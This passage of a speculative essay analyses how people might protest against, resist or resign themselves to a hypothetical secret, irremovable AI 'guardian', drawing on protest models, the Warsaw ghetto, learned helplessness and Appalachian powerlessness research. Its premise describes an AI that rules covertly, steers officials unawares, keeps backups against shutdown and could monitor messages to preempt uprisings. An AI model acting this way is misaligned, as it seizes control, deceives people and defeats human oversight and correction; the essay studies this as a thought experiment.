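Here p is her estimate of the chance that her acting would help remove the guardian (it is unrelated to the p-values reported for experiments). B is the value to her of its removal, E is the value to her of acting whether or not it succeeds, and C is what she would lose by acting. E might include the relief of saying what she thinks, the company of friends or the feeling of having done her duty.

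Suppose removal is worth 100 points to a potential protester and protesting is worth 5 points in itself. The downsides of protesting amount to 12 points for her under a ruler who punishes protesters, but only 2 points, for the train fare and a lost afternoon, under a guardian that tolerates protest.

| | No chance of removal (p = 0) | Some chance (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler who punishes (C = 12) | 5 < 12, she stays home | 15 > 12, she protests |
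| Guardian that tolerates protest (C = 2) | 5 > 2, she protests | 15 > 2, she protests |

Under the punishing ruler, she protests only if she thinks the chance of success is above 7 percent, which is (C − E)/B. Under the tolerant guardian, she protests even if she is sure that nobody can remove it. If most people are like her, protesters could fill the streets every weekend even though hardly any of them expect to achieve anything.

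Even if the guardian tolerates protest, people who don't think protesting is worth the time and effort for its own sake need some hope of removing the guardian before they will protest. Henrik stopped marching in April, when he learned that nobody could switch the guardian off, so marching itself must have been worth less to him then than a free Saturday. The cannery records in December made him angry enough to march for its own sake, though they did not make removal any more likely.

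The model also implies, more surprisingly, that some people who fear removal would protest against the guardian only if they were sure it would survive. For the parent whose child is on a ventilator, B might be −100. If E is 5 and C is 2, that parent joins a protest when p = 0 but stays away when p = 0.1, because the protest might then succeed.

A guardian probably has less reason to punish protesters than a dictator does. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, a short profile of the American economist, explains that a ruthless ruler can make revolt dangerous for each individual by punishing participants heavily. Dictators do this because protest threatens them, even when nobody intends a revolution. In *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, Apolte argues that Tullock failed to consider revolutions that arise unintentionally from what individuals do when they have little to lose by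 acting. A dictator who permits small marches therefore risks being overthrown by them, a risk that a guardian that cannot be removed does not face. Punishing people would also make them unhappy, which the guardian wants to avoid.

However, E and C are not entirely separate. Courtois and colleagues describe a model by the economist John Roemer in which harsher penalties make people angrier and a revolution more likely, so the ruler never imposes the maximum penalty. Conversely, a guardian's tolerance might make protest less likely. A march may not feel much like defiance if the guardian closes the roads for it and provides drinking water, and some people might stay home because protesting had become too easy. Nobody knows how much this would reduce protest.

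### Does one person's participation matter anyway?

For almost everyone, p = 0.1 is far too high if p means the chance that one's own participation makes the difference. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people in a large group have little reason to work for a benefit they will all share, since each can leave the work to the others (the free-rider problem). Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied the argument to revolts.

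In Courtois and colleagues' simplified version, a person deciding whether to join a revolt considers three possibilities. The rebels may win easily, in which case she will enjoy the new regime whether or not she joins. They may lose badly, in which case joining won't help. Or the two sides may be so evenly matched that her joining tips the balance. She gains by joining only in this last case, so p is its probability.

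In a country of many millions, p might be one in a million. If removing the ruler is worth 100 points to a citizen, pB is then 0.0001 points, compared with zero under an irremovable guardian. That difference is too small to keep anyone from joining a revolt. On this argument, the people who joined ordinary revolts must have had other reasons, and most of those reasons would still apply after people learned that the guardian is permanent. A p of 0.1 would be realistic only for a few people, such as an engineer who thinks she might know the password.

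The argument is less convincing for people who care about others. In the model in Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles*, one person's chance of being decisive shrinks in proportion as the population grows. But if she gives some weight to what every other citizen would gain, the total benefit she sees grows in the same proportion, and the two effects cancel out. For example, if she values each other citizen's gain at 3 points, pB stays at about 3 points whether the country has one million people or a hundred million. That would be enough to get her to protest if the downside for her were 2 points. Under a guardian that she knows is irremovable, pB is zero however much she cares about everyone else, so permanence would remove a reason to protest that only altruists had.

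Evidence also suggests that protesters consider whether their side can win. *Rational Choice and the Dynamics of Collective Political Action* (Finkel and Muller, 1998) used interviews with a national sample of West Germans between 1987 and 1989. People were more likely to protest later if, in 1987, they were dissatisfied with what the government provided and believed that group action could succeed and that their own participation was important. Private rewards, such as social approval or the satisfaction of expressing oneself, mattered less.

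Finkel, Muller and Opp (1989), in *Personal Influence, Collective Rationality, and Mass Political Action*, had earlier proposed two reasons why people don't leave protest to others. Some people think they personally have influence, and others reason as members of a group that can succeed only if everyone does their part. Finkel and Muller expect neither belief to lead people to protest for a hopeless cause. This counts against the idea that permanence would change little, and because they measured beliefs before the protests, people could not have adopted those beliefs to justify having protested. But the West Germans lived in a democracy, where they could remove their rulers, and some of their protests amounted to signing a petition.

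The evidence from Leipzig is weaker. Researchers surveyed 1,300 residents in late 1990 about the demonstrations of fall 1989, and many said they had believed their own actions were influential. Lohmann objects that these people already knew the demonstrations had succeeded, and might well have answered differently after a failure. She adds that their belief need not have been an illusion, since one person has some chance of being decisive.

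Permanence would also affect some of the rewards in E. Shadmehr distinguishes the expressive benefits of protest, which people get whether or not they win, from "pleasure in agency", which they get only from taking part in a movement that succeeds. For example, someone may know that a revolution does not need her and still want to be able to tell her grandchildren that she was there. No movement could succeed in removing an irremovable guardian, so strictly speaking E should include only the expressive benefits.

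E has a more basic problem. Tullock included an "entertainment value" in his calculation, and another economist widened this to a "psychic income" that covers everything from a sense of duty to a taste for violence. The political theorist Brian Barry objected, as Courtois and colleagues report, that theories of this kind can explain anything. Whether or not people protest, one can set E afterwards to fit what they did. Predicting how many people would protest against a guardian would require measuring E beforehand, and asking people about an imaginary guardian might not help much. The model is more useful for working out what would change if the guardian became harsher or the public lost hope.

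### How disagreement could start or stop a wave of protest

The discussion so far has assumed that each person decides alone. In practice people watch each other, partly because protesting is safer in a large crowd than in a small one. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) describes this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for her and she joins too.

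His best-known example has 100 people standing in a square, whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else has a threshold low enough to follow. Newspapers would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

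People's beliefs about whether the guardian is permanent can change how many others must join an attack before they do. Suppose the downside of attacking a data center is 12 points for someone acting alone, and 0.1 points less for each other person who takes part. Suppose also that a woman values the attack in itself at 5 points. If she is certain that the guardian is permanent, she joins once more than 70 others have. If she thinks her participation has a 5 percent chance of helping to remove the guardian, and she values removal at 100 points, she joins once more than 20 others have.

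In a crowd like Granovetter's, one person changing her mind might determine whether one person attacks or everyone does. The person with threshold 1 hears an engineer explain that the guardian has thousands of backups and decides to wait for a second attacker, so the attack ends with one person. A week later she hears the rumor about the password and goes back to her old threshold, and all 100 attack, even though the other 99 have not changed their minds.

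Granovetter also found that how widely people's thresholds vary can matter as much as the average. He modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above that point, nearly everyone does, because enough people have low thresholds to keep the chain going. If thresholds vary much more widely, participation falls back toward half, since many people would never join. Two populations could therefore be equally doubtful on average about the guardian's permanence, yet only the more divided one would revolt.

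Chance also affects whether an uprising starts. If a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent and 100 residents gather at random, the crowd produces one rioter or none about half of the time. So if one city had a quiet month while another had an uprising, that would not show that the two cities disagreed about the guardian. People may also hide their opposition in public (preference falsification), so an uprising might surprise everyone.

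These chains matter most for acts that take great effort or risk. When protest is easy and safe, everyone who values it for its own sake enough to outweigh the effort and risk has a threshold of 0 and needs no one to go first. In a Hong Kong experiment that Shadmehr discusses, potential protesters even became less likely to turn out when they learned that others were more likely to. Shadmehr's explanation is that a protest with a modest goal needs relatively few people, so those who expect a big crowd feel free to stay home, whereas an attempt to topple a strong regime needs so many that each person is encouraged by the others. Marches to complain about the guardian might then shrink when everyone expects them to be large, while attempts to remove it would tend to grow as more people joined.

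Somebody still has to go first in a dangerous attempt. Sailors planning a mutiny used to sign their names in a circle so the captain could not tell who signed first, though Courtois and colleagues note that the known cases involved crews of only about twenty. A guardian that reads everyone's messages would know who signed first. It might also know roughly how many others each person would need to see join before joining. It could then stop most uprisings by convincing the few people who would otherwise join second or third that it is permanent, without having to convince the whole public.

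## Anger and resistance without a prospect of success

Even people who are convinced that a guardian is permanent might stay as angry as before. Research on protest has found that people who see little chance of success are less willing to join lawful protests, but they are not necessarily less angry, and some become more willing to break the law.

### Anger, shared identity and belief in success

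Psychologists usually explain protest by three motives. People are angry that someone has wronged their group, they identify with the group, and they believe it can change things by acting together (efficacy). A nurse, for example, is more likely to join a strike if her hospital's low pay angers her, if being a nurse matters to her, and if she expects the strike to work. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 effects from earlier research and found that a sense of injustice, identity and efficacy each had a medium-sized effect when considered alone.

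Whether people resist without hope of success depends on how anger and hope combine. If their effects add up, someone who is angry enough may protest without any hope, but if they multiply, even the strongest anger has no effect without some hope. *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* (Tausch, Becker and colleagues, 2011) describes three earlier experiments in which anger and efficacy independently predicted people's willingness to act, which is closer to adding up. But ordinary protesters seldom think success is strictly impossible, so this result may not hold for people with no hope at all.

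Hopelessness might also reduce the anger itself. According to some theories of emotion, people get angry partly because they feel strong enough to confront whoever wronged them. Tausch and colleagues found the opposite in a survey of 466 British Muslims, where those with less faith in their political influence were angrier about British foreign policy. With the other measures held constant, each one-point rise in that faith went with an average drop of 0.20 points in anger (p < .001). However, the questions about influence included whether people could rely on the government to do the right thing, and people who distrust a government will naturally be angrier about what it does.

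Identity could be a weak motive against a guardian, since the wronged group would be all of humanity and few people think of themselves mainly as humans. But *La reconsideración de la motivación moral para predecir la acción colectiva*, an article on moral motives for protest, argues that any violation of a moral conviction motivates people to change the situation, and that this motivation leads them to identify with the relevant group. Someone convinced that nobody may rule without consent might therefore join a narrower group of people who think the same, even if the guardian had only ever helped her.

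### When lawful protest seems useless

Most research on these motives is about peaceful actions such as demonstrations and petitions. Tausch and colleagues suspected that efficacy has the opposite effect on rule-breaking, so that people become more willing to break rules when they think their group is powerless. They tested this in three surveys.

In January 2008, students in the German state of Hesse answered questions about newly introduced tuition fees. They rated whether students could stop the fees and how likely they themselves were to take actions ranging from signing a legal complaint to blocking a highway or throwing stones. Muslim students at a university in northern India answered questions about the disadvantages Muslims faced there and about violence by Muslim groups. British Muslims recruited through a Facebook advertisement answered questions about lawful protest against British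 foreign policy and about violence against military and civilian targets.

| Who answered | What they were rating | B for efficacy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 332 German students | Own likelihood of lawful protest | 0.36 | < .001 |
| 332 German students | Own likelihood of blocking roads or buildings, or disturbing events | 0.12 | .079 |
| 332 German students | Own likelihood of violence | −0.02 | .025 |
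| 157 Muslim students in India | Sympathy for violence by Muslim groups | −0.16 | .196 |
| 466 British Muslims | Own willingness to protest lawfully | 0.16 | .050 |
| 466 British Muslims | Support for violence against military targets | −0.06 | .016 |
| 466 British Muslims | Support for violence against civilians | −0.01 | .619 |

The answer scales differ, so the effect sizes cannot be compared across rows. The signs mostly fit the prediction, but the link between low efficacy and violence is small where it appears at all, and chance could easily explain the Indian result. Nearly all the German students said they were very unlikely to be violent, so the German result depends on the answers of a few students. Blocking roads was, if anything, associated with high efficacy, perhaps because so many students were doing it that it had come to seem normal.

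All three surveys measured what people said rather than what they did, and each asked them only once. A student attracted to violence for other reasons may then persuade himself that peaceful protest is useless. Experiments can rule this out, and Tausch and colleagues mention one by Wright and others (1990) in which people chose to break rules when they had no way to move from a disadvantaged group into an advantaged one. In another experiment, people whose group was stuck with low status insulted the other group more, apparently because they had nothing to lose. Insulting people in a laboratory is much less serious than attacking a data center, but being stuck did not make the participants docile.

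It also matters what people have lost hope in. Someone who thinks petitions are useless may still think sabotage would work. The German students were answering while a lawsuit against the fees was underway, so even the pessimists had some reason to hope. Tausch and colleagues point out that rule-breaking can be strategic, since it can win over outsiders or provoke the authorities into overreacting. No such strategy could remove an irremovable guardian, so people who would break the law only to bring it down would no longer have a reason to. They might still use sabotage to draw attention to a grievance or to bargain over a smaller demand.

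Contempt may matter more than despair. In all three surveys, people who felt more contempt were more willing to use or support violence. Anger predicted lawful protest better than contempt did in Germany and Britain. It had no detectable link with violence in Germany or India, but in Britain angrier people were also more supportive of attacks on military targets. People tend to feel anger toward someone they have some control over and want to reconcile with. Contempt often grows out of unresolved anger, when people have no control and no longer want to reconcile. A guardian that ignored complaints for years would create good conditions for contempt. But this research is about contempt for other people, and it may be hard to despise something that outthinks you and keeps you safe.

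### The Warsaw ghetto uprising

The Warsaw ghetto uprising is the best-known case of people fighting without hope of success. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* explains that the Germans established the ghetto in October 1940 and confined about 400,000 Jews there. In the summer of 1942, they deported most of them to the Treblinka killing center. When German forces came to clear out the ghetto in April 1943, Jewish fighters attacked them. At least 7,000 Jews died fighting or in hiding, and the Germans later murdered most of the people they captured.

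Sociologists often explain why protest movements start by pointing to a political opportunity, such as a split in the government or a powerful new ally. The Jewish fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto had hardly any opportunity. Einwohner (2003), in *Opportunity, honor, and action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943*, argues that they fought because they lacked one, and that their hopelessness helped make honor a motive. If they would die whether they submitted or fought, they could at least choose how. Fighting also let them show that they were strong and proud, against the Nazis' portrayal of them as subhuman.

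Einwohner later compared Warsaw with the ghettos in Vilna and Łódź in a book that drew on about 120 video testimonies by survivors. In *Hope and Honor*, a review of the book, Ozacky Stern (2024) explains that the ghettos responded differently largely because people had different beliefs about what would happen to them. Most people in the Vilna ghetto opposed armed resistance. Jacob Gens, the head of its Jewish council, told them that they would survive if they kept working, and they held on to that hope. Members of the Vilna underground fled to the nearby forests to join the partisans. The Łódź ghetto was isolated from its surroundings, and nobody in it took up arms. In Warsaw, more people had concluded that the Germans would kill them all whatever they did.

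Hope kept people in Vilna from fighting, and losing it helped people in Warsaw to begin, which is close to the reverse of the claim that hopelessness ends resistance. But the Warsaw fighters may not have been entirely without hope. *Call for Resistance by the Jewish Military Organization in the Warsaw Ghetto* (1943), an appeal from that January published in translation by German History in Documents and Images, promises that "whoever defends himself has a chance of being saved". The organization was trying to recruit people, so it may have promised more than its members believed, but they evidently thought that honor alone would not persuade everyone. The testimonies may also overstate the role of honor, because survivors recorded them decades later, knowing how the uprising had ended and how much people had come to admire it.

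### Why most people in the ghettos did not fight

If hopelessness were enough to make people fight, many ghettos should have had uprisings. The political scientist Evgeny Finkel (not the Finkel who studied West German protesters) collected data on more than a thousand ghettos for *The Phoenix Effect of State Repression* (2015). He counted an uprising only if it was organized, open and armed, and took place inside the ghetto.

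| Region, by 1939 borders | Ghettos | Uprisings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Poland | 317 | 23 | 7.3% |
| Rest of Poland | 360 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Soviet Union | 328 | 3 | 0.9% |

That makes 30 uprisings in 1,005 ghettos, or about 3 percent. Almost all took place when the Germans were destroying the ghetto or the people inside believed the Germans soon would. This fits Einwohner's argument that people fought when they had given up hope. But the Germans destroyed many other ghettos without an uprising, so despair alone was not enough to cause one.

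Finkel's explanation is that resisters needed skills. When a state persecutes particular activists, those who escape learn how to run a secret organization and can later use those skills against a much more violent regime. In eastern Poland, the Polish government had persecuted Jewish communists before the war, and from 1939 to 1941 the Soviet occupiers persecuted Zionists, who wanted a Jewish homeland in Palestine. Ghettos were more likely to rebel in towns where more people had belonged to the Zionist Organization. Finkel detected no effect of a ghetto's population, or of whether the Germans had walled it in.

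The Zionists also cared more about honor and generally preferred a symbolic last fight inside the ghetto, while the communists preferred to smuggle people into the forests. In Kraków the Zionist underground wanted to rebel but was too weak and unskilled. In Białystok it had the skills and persuaded the communists to join its uprising. So honor may explain why people wanted to fight, but only the groups with enough skill managed to.

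Even where an uprising took place, most people did not join it. The Białystok fighters fought German tanks and aircraft without the rest of the ghetto, according to The Jerusalem Post's *In ‘Ordinary Jews,’ Evgeny Finkel explores survival strategies adopted during the Holocaust*, a review of Finkel's later book. Israel National News' *Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* counts about 5,000 Jewish fighters in the Generalgouvernement, the part of Poland under a German civil administration, or about one for every 300 of the roughly 1.5 million Jews who had lived there in 1939.

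Others cooperated or collaborated with the authorities, coped or complied, or escaped, according to a summary of the book by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. Many of them had children or parents to look after, while the fighters were mostly young people without families of their own. A father who stayed with his children may have been just as angry as those who fought.

### What a murderous regime can reveal about a benevolent guardian

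The Nazis were murdering the people they ruled, whereas the guardian is supposed to protect its people. In the model pB + E > C, C is what a person loses by resisting. It was close to zero for people in Warsaw who were sure the Germans would kill them anyway. C is much higher for someone living under a guardian. Even if she has no hope of removing it, she still has a job, a family and perhaps fifty more years of life, and she could lose all of that by attacking a power station.

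Her situation is therefore more like that of the people in Vilna who thought they could survive by working, except that her hope might be justified. If the threat of death turned despair into revolt, a guardian that threatens nobody should face much less armed resistance. People might start to feel threatened if it secretly decided who could have children, or if they believed it was lying about its intentions.

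Honor could more easily motivate resistance to the guardian, since people can be humiliated without being in danger. Being ruled for your own good by something that thinks you can't handle the truth is an insult, and some people would want to show that they had not submitted, if only so they could tell their children. But there are much less risky ways to do that than an armed attack, such as refusing the guardian's gifts, keeping up an elected parliament it didn't recognize, or marching every year on the anniversary of its discovery.

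If Finkel is right about skills, experienced activists would organize most of the resistance. While it was hidden, the guardian might have foiled their plans for decades, as Asimov's Machines did to the Society for Humanity. But activists who blamed their failures on bad luck would have learned nothing about evading it. When the guardian was discovered, they would be less prepared than the Białystok underground was and would face a far more capable opponent.

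### Imagining a society ruled by secret plots

One set of experiments also resembles the guardian case, because it asked ordinary people to imagine that someone was secretly ruling them. In *Resolving the Puzzle of Conspiracy Worldview and Political Activism* (Imhoff, Dieterle and Lamberty, 2021), some participants imagined they were confident that a few powerful groups decided the fate of millions and that politicians were their puppets. Others imagined only suspecting something like this, or living in a society whose government and media were trustworthy. They then rated how likely they would be to take each of 20 political actions. These included voting, hacking computers to influence an election, and violently attacking a person in power (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, *A belief in the existence of conspiracies seems to go hand-in-hand*, 2020).

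Imhoff and colleagues ran the experiment in Germany and repeated it in the United States. People who imagined being sure of secret rule were much less willing to take lawful action than those who imagined a trustworthy society (d = −1.00 in Germany and −0.81 in the United States), and much more willing to take unlawful action (d = 1.01 and 1.02). Participants still preferred lawful to unlawful action overall, but the gap was narrower among those who imagined secret rule.

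This resembles the pattern Tausch and colleagues were looking for, but despair may not explain it. People who only suspected secret rule were about as willing to break the law as people who were sure of it, although those who were sure should have had less hope. Both groups may instead have reasoned that rulers who ignore the rules can't expect others to follow them. If so, some people would be willing to break the law under a guardian even if they thought they could remove it, and proof that it was permanent might not make them any more willing.

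The researchers excluded many participants, often because they had answered from their own point of view instead of the one they were asked to imagine. That left 138 of 194 people in Germany and 255 of 402 in the United States, who may have been unusually good at imagining another point of view. Hacking an election is also much harder than imagining doing so. Imhoff stresses that the results don't show that believing in conspiracies leads to violence.

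The scenarios also differed from the case of a guardian because they didn't describe the secret groups as well-meaning or impossible to remove, and participants probably pictured selfish humans whom a journalist could expose and a court could convict. Participants might well have been less willing to attack anyone if the secret rulers had prevented a nuclear war.

### Where anger at the guardian might go

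If the guardian is permanent, demanding an end to its rule is hopeless, but people could still put its builders on trial. The public might therefore turn its anger from the guardian to people such as the builders, partly because action against them could succeed.

Something like this happened in the Nazi ghettos. Ozacky Stern reports that people in Łódź resisted their Jewish leader, Chaim Rumkowski, rather than the Nazis. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*, resistance fighters in Warsaw planned to assassinate the chief of the Jewish police. The Germans controlled the ghettos partly through these men, who had real power over the people inside, so they were not random scapegoats. But they had far less power than the Germans and were much easier to reach.

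In the British survey, respondents with less faith in their political influence were slightly more supportive of violence against military forces, but not of violence against civilians. Hopelessness was linked to hostility toward the people carrying out the policy they objected to, and did not seem to make them hostile to everyone.

None of this evidence involves anger at a machine, so we can only guess whom people would target under a guardian. The developers would be the obvious targets if they were still alive. In Henrik's case they were dead, so the inquiry he demanded could produce a report but not a conviction. People who wanted someone to punish might turn to the company that had employed the developers, or to AI researchers who had nothing to do with the guardian.

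People might be even angrier at officials who knew about the guardian and kept quiet than at the engineers, because the officials broke their duty to the public. The officials could also lose their jobs or go to prison, so a campaign against them would have a realistic goal. But it would be hard to tell who knew. A guardian could use a minister's briefings to steer her without her suspecting it, and her rivals would have a strong incentive to claim she knew.

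People who cooperate with the guardian after its discovery would be the most numerous and closest targets for anger. A fisherman who thinks nobody should ask the guardian for anything can't hurt it, but he can refuse to speak to a neighbor who does, or cut the neighbor's nets. Contempt may also be easier to feel for a neighbor than for a superintelligence. This contempt would often be unfair, since almost everyone would depend on the guardian for electricity or medicine, and the fisherman himself would probably sell his catch in a market it ran.

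Others might attack machines in general, such as delivery robots or a hospital's diagnostic software. Most of these machines might have nothing to do with the guardian, and destroying them could hurt patients and put people out of work. But most people believe machines can't suffer the way humans can, so someone who would never hurt a person might think it harmless to smash a robot.

The guardian would presumably want to protect all these people from each other. If it prosecuted guilty officials, it might satisfy some of the angry people, but others would accuse it of sacrificing its servants to save itself. Protecting cooperators would also be awkward, because if it kept watch over Henrik's boat, his neighbors would be even surer he was on its side.

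## When people stop trying to resist

Most people living under a guardian would probably not attack a data center or damage a neighbor's property. Many would object for a while and then become resigned to its rule. They would look much like people who approve of the guardian, but some might resist again if they saw a chance. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how animals and people stop trying. Other researchers have described something similar in a community that kept losing and among users of digital services.

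### Learned helplessness

The research began by accident. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 electric shocks, each paired with a tone, and later put them in a shuttlebox, a cage with a low barrier across the middle, where a dog could end a shock by jumping to the other side. Dogs without the earlier experience learned this very easily, but most of the previously shocked dogs never learned it.

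Martin Seligman and Steven Maier suspected that these dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 1967 they tested this with three groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, at the same moments, but could not end them. The third group received no shocks. Only the second group later failed to learn to escape in the shuttlebox, so the shocks alone could not explain the failure.

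Seligman and Maier defined control by comparing two probabilities. A dog controls whether a shock ends if

P(shock ends | the dog acts) ≠ P(shock ends | the dog does not act)

If the two probabilities are equal for everything the dog could do, it has no control. By this standard Henrik has no control over whether the guardian stays, because the probability that its rule ends is zero whether or not he marches. But suppose he gets a larger cod quota 70 percent of the time when he applies and 10 percent when he doesn't. Then he has some control over the quota, and would lose it if he concluded from the failure of the marches that applying was useless too.

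People seem to carry this lesson from one task to another. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) exposed college students to an unpleasant tone they could not stop, or gave them unsolvable problems. The students then had to escape a noise or solve anagrams. Those who had lacked control generally did worse, even when the second task had little to do with the first. Similarly, a citizen who had given up on removing the guardian might not bother to contest an incorrect tax bill.

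The theory didn't easily explain why the dogs recovered after two or three days, since an animal that had learned that effort was useless shouldn't forget it so quickly. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman concluded that they had got it backwards. Passivity is the unlearned, default response to prolonged bad events, and what animals learn is that they have control.

The evidence comes mostly from rats that receive tail shocks, which some of them can stop by turning a wheel. Baratta and colleagues explain that uncontrollable shocks strongly activate serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, which makes the rats passive and fearful. When a rat can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and dampens those cells' activity. Researchers produced the same passivity without shocks by activating the cells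 with drugs, and prevented it by suppressing the cells during uncontrollable shocks. Earlier experience of control also protects an animal. Dogs that had first received shocks they could escape did not become passive after later shocks they couldn't.

Under the old theory, failed revolts would teach people to be passive, whereas under the new one, prolonged unpleasantness would make them passive unless they had enough experience of control to protect them. A benevolent guardian would presumably inflict little that resembles repeated shocks, so comfortable people might hardly be affected. People who had once run a union branch or a town council might hold out longer than those who had never run anything, even if the guardian had always decided the bigger questions for them. However, this is a large extrapolation from experiments on rats with a wheel.

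The dogs were mistaken to stay put, because they could have escaped, but someone who stops trying to remove an irremovable guardian is not making a mistake. She may have correctly concluded that another march is not worth her time, and feel no worse for it. If a way out appeared, she would take it at once, whereas someone who had become helpless might not. Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982) point out in *Changing the World and Changing the Self* that experimenters had to drag the helpless dogs to the safe side.

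### From protest to passivity

Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed in 1975 that people first fight for a lost freedom, as reactance theory predicts, and later give up, as helplessness theory predicts. Someone who expects to have control responds to her first failures with anger and extra effort. After enough failures she decides she has no control and gives up. The more control she expected, and the more the outcome matters to her, the angrier she gets at first and the more passive she becomes later. Someone who never expected any control skips the anger. If this is right, citizens of democracies would protest harder against a guardian than people who had lived under dictators all their lives, and would become more passive once their protests had failed.

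*Don't Tread on Me*, a review of reactance research (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), reports that people seem most motivated to win back a freedom when doing so looks moderately difficult, and less motivated when it looks impossible. In the studies of speed limits and phone bans, people rationalized a restriction that was certain. People who have become helpless, however, may mind a restriction as much as ever.

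In *Reactance and Helplessness Following Exposure to Unsolvable Problems* (1988), Mario Mikulincer tested the prediction that people who face problems they can't solve first try harder and then give up. He gave students one unsolvable problem, four, or none, and then another task. He found the predicted pattern in students who tended to blame themselves when things went wrong. After one unsolvable problem, they were more frustrated and hostile than students who tended to blame circumstances, and they did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent than the others and their performance fell.

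Most people who lost to a superintelligence would probably blame its power rather than their own shortcomings, so they might fight less hard at first but also feel less defeated later. Activists who blamed their failures on poor organization would be more likely to work hard on the next attempt and to burn out after several.

Outside the laboratory, Baum, Fleming and Reddy compared people who had been out of work for different lengths of time in *Unemployment stress* (1986). They found signs of reactance early in unemployment and helplessness later. But if people who keep trying tend to find jobs, those still unemployed will look more helpless on average even if nobody has changed. Nobody could escape a guardian by trying harder, so persistent people would remain in the population, and it might grow passive more slowly than this comparison suggests.

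Other evidence for the sequence is mixed. Rothbaum and colleagues call it "far from clear-cut" and suspect that people often go back and forth between protest and passivity, as Henrik does. Peggy Thoits, a sociologist who studied how people cope with stress, likewise described the experiments on giving up and renewed effort as inconsistent. A second threat can also make people more reactive than the first. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "reactive spiral", in which someone still angry about one threat to her freedom becomes more sensitive to the next. If journalists revealed a new secret about the guardian every week, the public might therefore stay angry much longer than if everything came out in one day.

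Rothbaum and colleagues also question whether passive people have given up on control at all. In their view, people who can't change the world to suit themselves often try to change themselves to suit the world, which they call secondary control. It can take several forms:

- People expect little, so that nothing can disappoint them.
- They count on luck instead of effort.
- They identify with someone powerful and feel that they share in the power.
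- They look for a meaning in their situation that helps them accept it.

Under a guardian, a woman might stop reading about attempts to remove it because she can't bear to get her hopes up again. Her brother might take pride in what "our" guardian has achieved. Neither protests, so a pollster who asked only about protest would put them in the same category. But she disapproves of the guardian as much as she ever did, while he is close to believing it has a right to rule.

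### Repeated defeat in an Appalachian valley

Whole communities can give up as well. As a young man, the political scientist John Gaventa went to the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee where outside companies controlled the land and most people were poor. He expected upheaval but found very little. His book *Power and Powerlessness* (1982) tries to explain why.

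In *Beyond the prepositions* (2020), Gaventa summarizes his answer using three dimensions of power that his supervisor, Steven Lukes, had distinguished. The elites got their way in decisions about resources. They also used their position to keep issues that threatened them off the agenda. Over time, they instilled a sense of powerlessness in people, who came to accept the situation. For example, a land company might first win a county vote on whether to raise its property taxes. Later it might keep the county from holding such a vote, and eventually it might not occur to anyone that the taxes could be higher.

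Defeat helps bring about this last stage. Gaventa's book has a chapter on how protest rose in the valley between 1929 and 1933 and was then put down. People who have lost often enough expect to lose again and stop raising the complaint, so the company no longer has to defeat it. They also get no practice in organizing, so they would be more likely to lose if they did try. Their children grow up without hearing the complaint and may take the silence for agreement.

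Fear can be a simpler cause of the same silence. If the company that owns your house also employs your brother, you may keep quiet about its taxes even if you think a protest has a good chance of succeeding. An observer would find it hard to tell this fear from hopelessness, as in East Germany after 1953.

People may also have been less silent than Gaventa thought. The political scientist James Scott objected in 1990 that Gaventa had underplayed resistance, some of which people may have hidden from researchers. Gaventa has since accepted much of this criticism. In his 2019 return to the subject, *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, he describes widespread resistance in the region, some of it new and some of it older resistance he had missed the first time. Small groups in communities that mining companies tightly controlled had grown into two large organizations, which fought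 unequal taxation and destructive mining across Tennessee and Kentucky.

Many people complained about a company's taxes once organizers gave them a realistic way to do so, so their earlier silence was poor evidence that they thought the taxes were fair. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) article on powerlessness, the sociologist Robb Willer says leaders must convince people that the status quo "is not the only way that things could be". An organizer could honestly say this about how an irremovable guardian distributes fishing quotas, though not about the guardian's rule itself.

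Resignation would also begin differently under a guardian. In the valley, it built up over generations as grievances slowly dropped out of public life. A hidden guardian could have kept every grievance against itself off the public agenda, perhaps with the help of covert persuasion, but its discovery would put them all on the agenda at once. People would start out paying close attention and would fall silent only after they tired of the subject. A guardian that tolerated protest also wouldn't give them the reasons for fear that a company town did.

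### Digital systems people feel unable to refuse

Many people already live with machines they dislike and feel they can do nothing about. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), by Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper, reports on a survey of 1,506 American adults about the personal data that marketers collect. In the survey, 84 percent agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65 percent agreed that they had come to accept having little. The researchers classed the 58 percent who agreed with both statements as resigned.

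These figures imply that about 69 percent of those who wanted control had accepted that they had little of it, compared with about 44 percent of everyone else. Part of this gap may exist because some people agree with any statement in a survey. So people who had accepted that they had little control were, if anything, more likely than others to want it. The survey suggests that many people who hand over their data just see no alternative, though marketers often argue that they must think they are getting a good deal.

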